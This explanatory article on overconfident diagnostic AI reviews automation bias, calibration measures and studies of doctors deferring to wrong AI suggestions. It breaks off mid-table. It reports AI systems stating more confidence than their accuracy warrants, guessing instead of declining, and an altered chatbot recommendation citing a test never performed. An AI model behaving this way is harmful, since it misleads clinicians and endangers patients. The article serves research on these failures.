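# Overconfident diagnostic AI and the risk of steering physicians toward wrong decisions

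## Diagnostic AI and the claim that its confidence misleads doctors

Diagnostic AI is software that takes information about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a written history, and returns a likely diagnosis. It is one form of clinical decision support, which also includes software that estimates a patient's risk or suggests treatment. On some narrow tasks, such as reading certain X-rays or photographs of skin, diagnostic AI now rivals specialists. It still makes mistakes, and a mistaken output often looks just like a correct one on the screen. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how people handle automated advice, first in aviation and later in medicine. The worry here is that a doctor who already has the right diagnosis will give it up because the software displays a wrong one with great confidence.

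*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a paper on the legal side of medical AI, describes a typical setting. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. She takes the history, examines the patient, collects the blood tests and the electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), and then consults a newly acquired AI system for chest pain, as her department's guideline requires. Suppose she already suspects a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and the screen shows "heart attack" with a probability of 92%. She can't treat both, because the anti-clotting drugs for a heart attack can kill someone with a torn aorta. A CT scan would help her decide, but it takes time that a heart-attack patient may not have. She may also face a legal risk, since Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal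 jeopardy*, reported research suggesting that doctors in her situation are more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they go against the software.

### What the software shows, and who uses it

How confident a system appears depends a good deal on its type. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, might label a mammogram with only a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast finding is, without indicating how certain the system is. Programs that read ECGs similarly print a phrase such as "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm) beside the tracing. Other classifiers attach a probability. In *Beyond overconfidence*, Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues (2026) describe a chest X-ray system that displays a 72% chance of fluid in a 78-year-old's lungs, give or take 11 points, and notes that its training patients were mostly younger. They concede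 that this system is largely fictional and that, in their view, existing systems mostly give a result without stating its uncertainty.

Risk scores estimate the chance of an event, for example that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff often see an alert only when the score crosses a threshold, so the absence of an alert is also an output. Treatment recommenders name a therapy, as IBM's Watson for Oncology did for cancer. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues cite Watson as a cautionary tale because IBM trained it on synthetic cases, hospitals adopted it with little real-world validation, and it recommended some unsafe treatments.

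Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, are the newest kind of diagnostic AI. A doctor can type in a case and get back a diagnosis with several paragraphs of reasoning. The response usually doesn't include a numerical confidence estimate unless she asks for one, so her impression of its certainty comes from the wording.

Most American doctors now use some AI at work, though far fewer use it to diagnose. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew on 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question about their own practice, 72% used at least one AI application, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The survey's headline figure of 81% includes 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024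 share. Paperwork came next, with 30% using AI to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% using it to document visits and billing. Only 17% used it for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024. Among doctors who considered this use relevant to their work, 45% expected to have adopted it by the end of 2026.

The 17% figure probably understates how often doctors get an AI's opinion on a diagnosis, because asking an LLM about the standard of care for a puzzling patient is close to asking what the patient has.

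### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking it. The idea comes from aviation. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly computerised airliners in simulated flights, looking for errors that arise when an automated cue replaces a vigilant search for information. These can be commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong directive or warning without checking it or despite evidence against it, or omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

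Both errors can occur in a hospital. The emergency doctor commits the first if she drops her correct suspicion of a torn aorta and treats a heart attack. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a real example from ECG reading: clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases ended in unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. For omission, *Deciding with the machine*, a paper on nursing, describes a novice who puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". The same paper describes a colleague who, after weeks of false sepsis alarms, dismisses the night's third alert by reflex. Over-reliance and under-reliance on a system can exist in the same hospital at the same time.

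*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the most instructive of the early experiments. In simulated flight tasks, 80 undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18.

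The aid also gave six wrong directives, all contradicted by the instruments. On average, the students followed 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the group without it, because the aid helped so much on the events it got right.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy but still made errors by following it. They guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

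Medicine took up the subject more slowly. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers from several fields and found 74 that met their criteria. Goddard's thesis, which gives the fullest account of the numbers, pools four health-care experiments comparing people who received wrong computer output with people who worked without it. The first group made the wrong decision 54% of the time (231 of 427), and the second 42% of the time (172 of 407). Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

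Writers on medical AI need to treat that figure with some care. None of the four experiments was much like a conversation with an LLM. Three concerned ECG reading, and in the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten drug orders. It is also easy to overlook the 42%, which reflects how often people got these hard tasks wrong unaided. On these numbers, nearly four in five of the errors in the advised group would have happened without any advice.

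To show that advice changed a clinician's mind, researchers have to record the clinician's answer before and after the advice, which a comparison between groups doesn't do. Goddard found four studies that did, and in 6% to 11% of cases the clinician switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Switches from wrong to correct were sometimes more common. In one of the studies, doctors using a diagnostic program switched to the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and away from it in 6%. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after clinicians consulted an online evidence system, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong.

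These percentages count all cases, including those where the system was right. The relevant rate for the emergency doctor is how often people abandon a correct answer when the system gives a wrong one. We can't calculate that rate from most of the old studies because, as Goddard complains, they rarely stated how accurate the system was. They also mixed diagnostic programs with search tools and had no control group for the changes in people's answers.

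Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature again and found 40 usable studies, only six of them from health care. They found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis, where the advice was hard to verify. Human-factors researchers had held that the bias arises only when people juggle several tasks, as pilots do. The finding is plausible because checking a proposed diagnosis can take nearly as much work as making one, which makes skipping the check more tempting than when a glance at a gauge is enough. Lyell and Coiera too found the evidence patchy, with few studies testing whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

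### The warning of March 2026

The topic moved from specialists to the public in March 2026, when an international group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a paper in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*. According to MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*, the group cautioned that current systems risk "steering doctors in the wrong direction" because they may be overconfident when wrong. The senior author, Leo Anthony Celi, a physician and MIT researcher, objected that doctors now use AI "as an oracle", and the group proposed a design that would signal its own uncertainty.

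The account supports this claim with two findings from earlier research. Doctors in intensive care units defer to AI systems they perceive as reliable, even against their own intuition. Both doctors and patients are more likely to accept wrong recommendations that seem authoritative.

The wording of the claim varies between accounts. In their January paper, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues wrote that radiologists and ICU staff are prone to follow "confident but wrong" suggestions. By June, The Korea Times (2026) was reporting that ICU studies show doctors deferring to AI "especially when it sounds certain". A doctor may follow a system because it seems reliable, given its good record in her hospital, because it seems authoritative, given the management's endorsement, or because it seems certain, given the 92% on the screen. Only the last reason concerns how confident the output looks.

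Spelled out, the warning rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Diagnostic AI is sometimes wrong while sounding sure.
2. Clinicians and patients follow it when it is wrong, even against a correct judgement of their own.
3. The appearance of certainty is part of the reason.
4. Following it is then a mistake, given what they could have known at the time.
5. The resulting errors reach patients.

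Either of these claims can be wrong without the other, and it matters which one is. The second combines two claims. Older experiments give decent support to the claim that people make more errors with wrong advice than with no advice. The claim that wrong advice makes people abandon a correct answer is stronger, and only studies that record their answers before they see the advice can test it.

The third premise is most of what distinguishes the MIT group's version. People followed bad automated advice long before software could write persuasively, and Skitka's students did so with an aid they estimated was wrong almost one time in five. If an assured tone or a high percentage adds nothing to this tendency, a more modest display will not correct it, even if the first two premises are true. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, it is plausible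 that the fluent language of LLMs makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies in that review tested this directly.

Someone could accept all of that and still reject the fourth premise. Skitka's students had instruments that they knew were always right, so following the aid against the instruments was plainly an error. The emergency doctor has no such instruments, and her own judgement is fallible too. If the system is right more often than she is on cases like this one, following it may be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. That doesn't help the patient, but it would be odd to call her decision a bias, and training her to trust herself more could do more harm than good.

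As for the fifth, a wrong decision has to go uncaught by a colleague, a further test, or the patient's visible failure to improve. That last safeguard may be weaker than it seems. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI wrongly sorted patients with a fictitious disease into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less so. In the first, the treatment worked moderately and equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it highly effective in the patients labelled sensitive. In the second, patients recovered at the same rate with or without the treatment, and the doctors did not notice that it had no effect. Lay people had made the same mistakes in an earlier study, which suggests a general weakness in judging cause and effect more than a special trust in AI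 among doctors. The researchers also say the effect may be smaller in real practice, particularly in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment to the patient's response.

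## Overconfidence: when stated certainty exceeds accuracy

The MIT group's warning depends on diagnostic AI being sometimes wrong while sounding sure. Nobody doubts that it is sometimes wrong. Overconfidence is a narrower charge, and it is easy to confuse with plain error, invented facts or an assertive tone. A system can have any one of these faults without the rest. Suppose the emergency doctor's patient really does have a torn aorta:

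- A system can simply be wrong. It gives "heart attack, 70%" in cautious language, and it is right about 70% of the patients for whom it gives that figure. This patient is one of the other 30%.
- It can invent facts. It names the torn aorta with a fair probability, then cites a clinical trial that never took place.
- It can be miscalibrated, meaning that its percentages don't match its record. It gives "torn aorta, 60%", cautiously and without inventing anything, though it is right 90% of the time when it gives that figure.
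- It can sound assertive. It writes "This is a torn aorta. Order a CT scan now", and it is right in 99 of every 100 cases where it writes this way.

A model is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. The 60% here is too low, which makes it underconfident. A single case can't show overconfidence, because diagnoses given with perfectly calibrated 95% confidence are still wrong one time in twenty. An accuracy score can't show it either. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that make the same diagnosis and are wrong equally often, but only one gives lower confidence when it is about to be wrong. A doctor could use that model's confidence figures to decide which cases need a second look.

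### Measuring calibration

A system is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of stated confidence, its accuracy equals that confidence. If C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this means Pr(Z = 1 | C = c) = c for every value c.

The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, for instance 80–90% in one bin and 90–100% in the next. Within each bin she takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

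$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the total number of answers, M is the number of bins, |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of those answers that are right, and conf is their average stated confidence.

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 cases. It assigns 95% confidence to 400 of its diagnoses and gets 320 of them right (80%). It assigns 70% confidence to the other 600 and gets 420 right (70%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.06.

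All of the model's six-point average calibration error comes from the 400 cases where it stated 95% confidence. At that confidence, 20 of the diagnoses should have been wrong, but 80 were. Doctors have the least reason to order another test in these cases, so the average makes the overconfidence look more tolerable than it is.

The ECE can also mislead because it ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident system and an overconfident one can get the same score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can also get a perfect score when its stated confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. The model in the example was right on 740 of 1,000 cases. If it had stated 74% confidence for every case, its ECE would have been zero, but the doctor would have had no way to tell from those figures which 260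 answers to distrust.

So researchers usually report a measure of discrimination as well, most often the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model in the example scores only about 0.56.

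### Three ways to read a model's confidence

An image classifier computes a probability for each label on its list, but according to *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, LLMs provide no such figure for a diagnosis. They build an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the answer can read as confident even when the underlying probabilities are split among several alternatives. Researchers therefore have to estimate the confidence indirectly.

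One way to measure an LLM's certainty is to look at the probabilities it computes for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter the model picked. With free text it is less clear which probability to use, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis in different tokens. Tang and Chen object more generally that these probabilities describe the next piece of text, not the medical decision. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which vendors don't always give. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models for this reason.

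The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100, which a doctor at the bedside can do with any chatbot. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it need not match the model's internal probabilities.

The remaining way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. If 18 of 20 replies are "torn aorta", the confidence is 90%. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* with 20 replies per question, and for open questions they grouped replies that meant the same thing. The weakness of this method is that a model that makes the same mistake 20 times is scored as 100% confident.

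On exam questions, a model's internal probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than the confidence it states. Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and earlier on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. All nine typically stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from about 0.7 to 0.87 for internal probabilities. GPT-3.5 was the most extreme case, with a stated confidence above 98 for 91% of its wrong answers. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, answers above the best cut-off in internal probability were right 98% of the time, and those below it 66%. Stated confidence separated the answers less well, with 95% right above the cut-off and 79% below.

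This advantage may not carry over to real consultations. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods of all three kinds on open-ended diagnosis, using synthetic consultations, real doctor-patient dialogues, and exam cases with the answer options removed. Internal probabilities and agreement clearly beat stated numbers on the exam cases, but some methods that ask the model did better on the two sets of dialogues. Ren and colleagues think that specialised medical terms distort the internal probabilities, and that the uneven frequency of diagnoses makes agreement less reliable. The exam cases came from the same database that Bentegeac and colleagues used, so the strong result for internal probabilities may partly reflect the type of material.

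For medical images, Byun and colleagues found that confidence figures based on agreement were generally better calibrated than the numbers models stated. Across their three mid-sized models, the average calibration error (on a variant of the ECE with equally filled bins) was 0.18 for agreement and 0.24 for stated numbers on closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, and 0.29 and 0.42 on open ones. For one of the three, Qwen3-VL-8B, the stated numbers were better calibrated. Rewording the request didn't reliably help, even when the prompt told the model to reason step by step.

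### Measurements on medical questions and images

Older LLMs were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 655 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in five specialties, each in three wordings (1,965 in total). Mean confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, and no model had a gap of more than six points. The weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B, a small model, stated about 76% confidence and was right 46% of the time.

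GPT-4o, however, stated 63% and was right 74% of the time, so in this test it was underconfident. The same model typically stated 90 or more in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues. The two studies used different questions and also asked for confidence in different ways. Omar and colleagues had the models divide 100% among the four options, while Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a single rating of the chosen answer. The way of asking probably explains a good part of the gap. If so, a doctor may get a very different confidence figure from the same model by phrasing the request differently.

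The best recent figures for text come from Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They gave six models 2,000 questions at the level of a medical degree from MedMCQA, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) each model would have had if it had stated 100% every time, which equals its share of wrong answers.

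| Model | Right answers | ECE | ECE if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, but by this measure its confidence ratings were hardly better calibrated than if it had answered 100% every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more mistakes, yet had roughly half the calibration error of always answering 100%. High accuracy can hide poor calibration because a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most ten percentage points on average.

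Boie and colleagues also found that calibration depended on the specialty. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Chance probably accounts for some of that spread, since even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error on 100 questions. Nor did the study control for how hard the questions were. I would also discount one of the paper's glosses,

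 that an ECE of 0.10 implies confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. That holds only if the whole error comes from overconfidence. A model that always stated 85% and was right 95% of the time would have the same ECE and be wrong in one decision in twenty.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were also overconfident in late 2025. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers to the same question agreed. It found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident despite low accuracy, as were Gemini-pro and DeepSeek-V3, and that the problem was worse in smaller models.

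The overconfidence is larger when models answer questions about medical images. Byun and colleagues tested eight open models, which anyone can download and run, on three sets of mostly radiological images with questions about the organ, the type of scan or the abnormality. They measured confidence by agreement across the 20 replies. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. InternVL3-8B had the smallest gap, with 81% confidence and 62% accuracy, and Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest, with 94% and 61%. Open questions produced larger gaps than closed ones, which is a concern for diagnosis because doctors don't get a list of options to choose from.

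Among the text models, bigger ones were generally better calibrated, but Byun and colleagues found no such pattern for images. Qwen3-VL-32B has four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Qwen3-VL-8B, yet it was still overconfident by 30 points. However, their largest model had only 38 billion parameters, and they tested none of the leading commercial systems. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) also reports overconfidence, whether the answer is right or wrong, in two even smaller models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

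Average overconfidence is fairly easy to remove. If the answers a model gives with 95% confidence have been right 65% of the time on cases with known answers, software can display 65% instead. Using Platt scaling, a standard version of this correction, Byun and colleagues cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on closed questions and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones. The AUROC did not change, because the correction shifts all the numbers without changing their order, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does. The more modest numbers have some value to doctors but give them little more help in spotting the mistakes.

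### Where the overconfidence comes from

Models are overconfident partly because of what developers train them to do. An LLM is first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Textbooks and articles mostly state their conclusions without hedging, so a confident statement is often the most likely continuation, whether or not the model has learned the facts. Exams that count only right answers add to the problem, since a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. Image classifiers can become overconfident because training keeps pushing the probability of the correct label towards 100% even after the classifier gets nearly all its training images right. Its confidence may then exceed its accuracy on new images.

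Developers then fine-tune an LLM by training it further on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. People may well prefer an answer that sounds sure. Tang and Chen argue that this stage raises accuracy but also inflates confidence. However, they base this on research from 2024, and the large differences between vendors in the table above suggest that the effect is not inevitable. Medical fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Byun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which training on radiology data improved accuracy but often worsened calibration.

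A model can also be well calibrated where its developers tested it and overconfident elsewhere. Suppose that in one hospital, nine in ten patients with a certain shadow on their X-ray have pneumonia, and a classifier correctly displays a 90% probability of pneumonia. In a clinic where pneumonia is ten times rarer relative to the other causes of that shadow, the odds fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, so the correct probability is 47%, but the classifier still displays 90%. If the patient has a disease that isn't on the classifier's list, the classifier may have to divide 100% among the wrong diseases.

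There is little direct evidence on unfamiliar patients. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the literature, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration. The studies that reported it often found LLMs overconfident when factually wrong, particularly in specialties with few resources to learn from.

Missing information also leads to overconfidence. Ren and colleagues describe an invented patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. An unreliable model diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98 and proposes surgery. When the patient mentions watery diarrhoea, it switches to a urinary tract infection with a confidence of 95. A better model would start with a confidence of around 60, ask about diarrhoea and whether anyone else was ill, and reach 90 for gastroenteritis only after learning that the patient's family fell sick after the same lunch.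 Exam questions rarely test how a model handles missing information, because they supply all the facts needed for an answer.

### Guessing instead of declining to answer

The newest models in these medical studies date from 2025. For the leading models of late 2026, the closest available evidence is a general test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. One domain is health, but none of the questions involve diagnosing a patient.

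Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half the cases where it failed to give the correct one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

The rates differ widely between vendors. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

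A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%. A model that knows a great deal can also guess freely and still make few mistakes overall. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate means about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and has the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, so it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer. Which of the two would serve a doctor better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

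Guessing is also not quite the same as overconfidence. The rate does not account for stated confidence, so a wrong answer given at 30% confidence would count the same as one given at 99%. It does show that some leading models still tend to answer when they could have declined, and that this tendency can change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall in the rate from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

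## Deference: giving up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion

An overconfident wrong answer has no effect if the doctor ignores it. The second premise of the MIT group's argument is that doctors often don't ignore it, even when their own diagnosis was right. This is hard to test because a doctor whose final diagnosis matches a wrong suggestion could have reached that diagnosis in several ways.

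Deference means adopting the AI's answer in place of a different judgement one had already formed. Suppose the emergency doctor's patient has a torn aorta, the screen shows "heart attack", and she writes down "heart attack". She deferred if she had already settled on the torn aorta and dropped it because of the screen. If she had already thought it was a heart attack before she opened the software, the AI's answer matched hers, and she would have made the same mistake without it.

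She might also have looked at the screen first and then taken the history with a heart attack in mind. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which an early piece of information influences later judgements. An anchored doctor has no right answer to give up because she never formed one, though she might have if the screen had been blank.

The evidence is mixed on whether it matters if doctors see an AI's suggestion before or after making up their own minds. Researchers at Columbia University found that doctors were noticeably more likely to follow the suggestion if they saw it first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. But Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which the order made no significant difference to accuracy. The 70 US physicians averaged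 85% on written cases when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physicians gave theirs first. Both results could be right, because an average score counts good advice along with bad, and seeing good advice early presumably helps.

False confirmation starts with the doctor's own mistake. She types that she suspects a heart attack, and the LLM repeats the error. Her diagnosis stays the same, but she may now feel sure enough to cancel the CT scan. In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, the LLM's answer included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them first, but all three matched in only 3% when the LLM answered first. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges and count correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones, so they don't show how often the LLM confirmed an error.

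A researcher can't distinguish these cases using only the final answers, so she has to record the doctors' diagnoses before and after the advice. Ideally, a control group also reconsiders its diagnoses without advice, because doctors change their minds about hard diagnoses anyway.

Experiments that record a doctor's first judgement before showing the AI's output reveal deference most clearly, but they may understate how much the AI influences doctors in practice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) point out in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that in most real settings the AI gives its output before the doctor has decided anything. A doctor who has just written down an answer may also stick to it more than one who only had a hunch.

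### Switch rates and weight on advice

A harmful switch is a change from a correct first judgement to a wrong AI suggestion. A beneficial switch is a change from a wrong first judgement to a correct suggestion. The most informative way to express them is as a share of the cases where such a switch was possible:

$$\text{harmful switch rate} = \Pr(\text{final answer wrong} \mid \text{first answer right, AI wrong})$$

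$$\text{beneficial switch rate} = \Pr(\text{final answer right} \mid \text{first answer wrong, AI right})$$

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) defines the harmful rate this way, but uses it to test scan-reading AI agents rather than doctors. It counts only cases that the agent had answered correctly before it received the false finding.

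That restriction makes a big difference. Imagine a doctor who sees 100 patients and is right about 80 of them at first. She then consults an AI that is right about 90, and the two make their mistakes independently:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 18 | 2 |

Suppose she adopts the AI's answer in half of the cases where exactly one of them is right. She gives up four of the eight correct diagnoses that the AI contradicts, a harmful switch rate of 50%. She also corrects nine of the 18 mistakes where the AI is right, so she ends up with 85 correct diagnoses instead of 80. Dividing the harmful switches by all 100 patients would give a rate of only 4%, so the 6% to 11% that Goddard found could reflect a much stronger tendency to give in.

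Some medical judgements are numbers, such as doses or risks, and a doctor can then move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

If a doctor intends to prescribe 40 mg of a drug, the software recommends 80 mg, and she settles on 60 mg, her weight on advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. Staying at 40 mg would give 0, and going to 80 mg would give 1. The value can also fall outside that range, as a final dose of 90 mg gives 1.25 and one of 30 mg gives −0.25. If she had planned on 80 mg from the start, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined.

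The weight measures how far she moved, but not whether the move was right. Moving helped if the correct dose was 60 mg, but if it was 40 mg, she is now prescribing 50% too much. When an adviser is as good as the person it advises and has reached its estimate independently, a sensible rule is to split the difference, which means a weight of 0.5. People usually move less than that. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites research in which the average weight was about 0.3, though general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with the help of an AI averaged 0.54.

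### Comparing good advice with bad

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that came close to how doctors now use LLMs. Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, the usual reference sources, or neither. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

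The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score, which was meant to measure the quality of their reasoning, depended heavily on whether they named the right disease. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned nine, while each correct supporting finding earned only one. On the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

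Each planted error probably had a larger effect than these figures indicate, because the averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, and the errors could hardly have misled the rest.

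Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that worsened over the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. ChatGPT's altered recommendation was a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. In support, it cited an electromyogram, a recording of the muscles' electrical activity, which the physicians had never received.

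A physician could have caught this error by noticing that the antibodies and drooping eyelids fitted myasthenia gravis much better, or by checking the case notes for the electromyogram. The researchers intended the errors to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

The trial is still weaker evidence of deference than it first appears. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the trial's preregistered plan, describes two groups with access to ChatGPT-4o and no group without AI. The gap between the groups therefore mixes the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. If physicians without AI would have scored 80% on these cases, the error-free advice added about five points and the partly wrong advice took away about seven. If they would have scored only 73%, the partly wrong advice did no net harm. The plan also does not mention recording a diagnosis before the advice.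 Without one, an answer of "ALS" does not show whether the physician abandoned myasthenia gravis or never thought of it.

Some of the harm is probably real, because it also appears in experiments that measure clinicians' accuracy without AI for comparison. Bihorac cites one led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians became 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw systematically biased AI predictions.

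An earlier mammography experiment, published in 2023, found a much larger gap between radiologists' accuracy with good advice and with bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, using suggestions that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers controlled. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The figures by experience level come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

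| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
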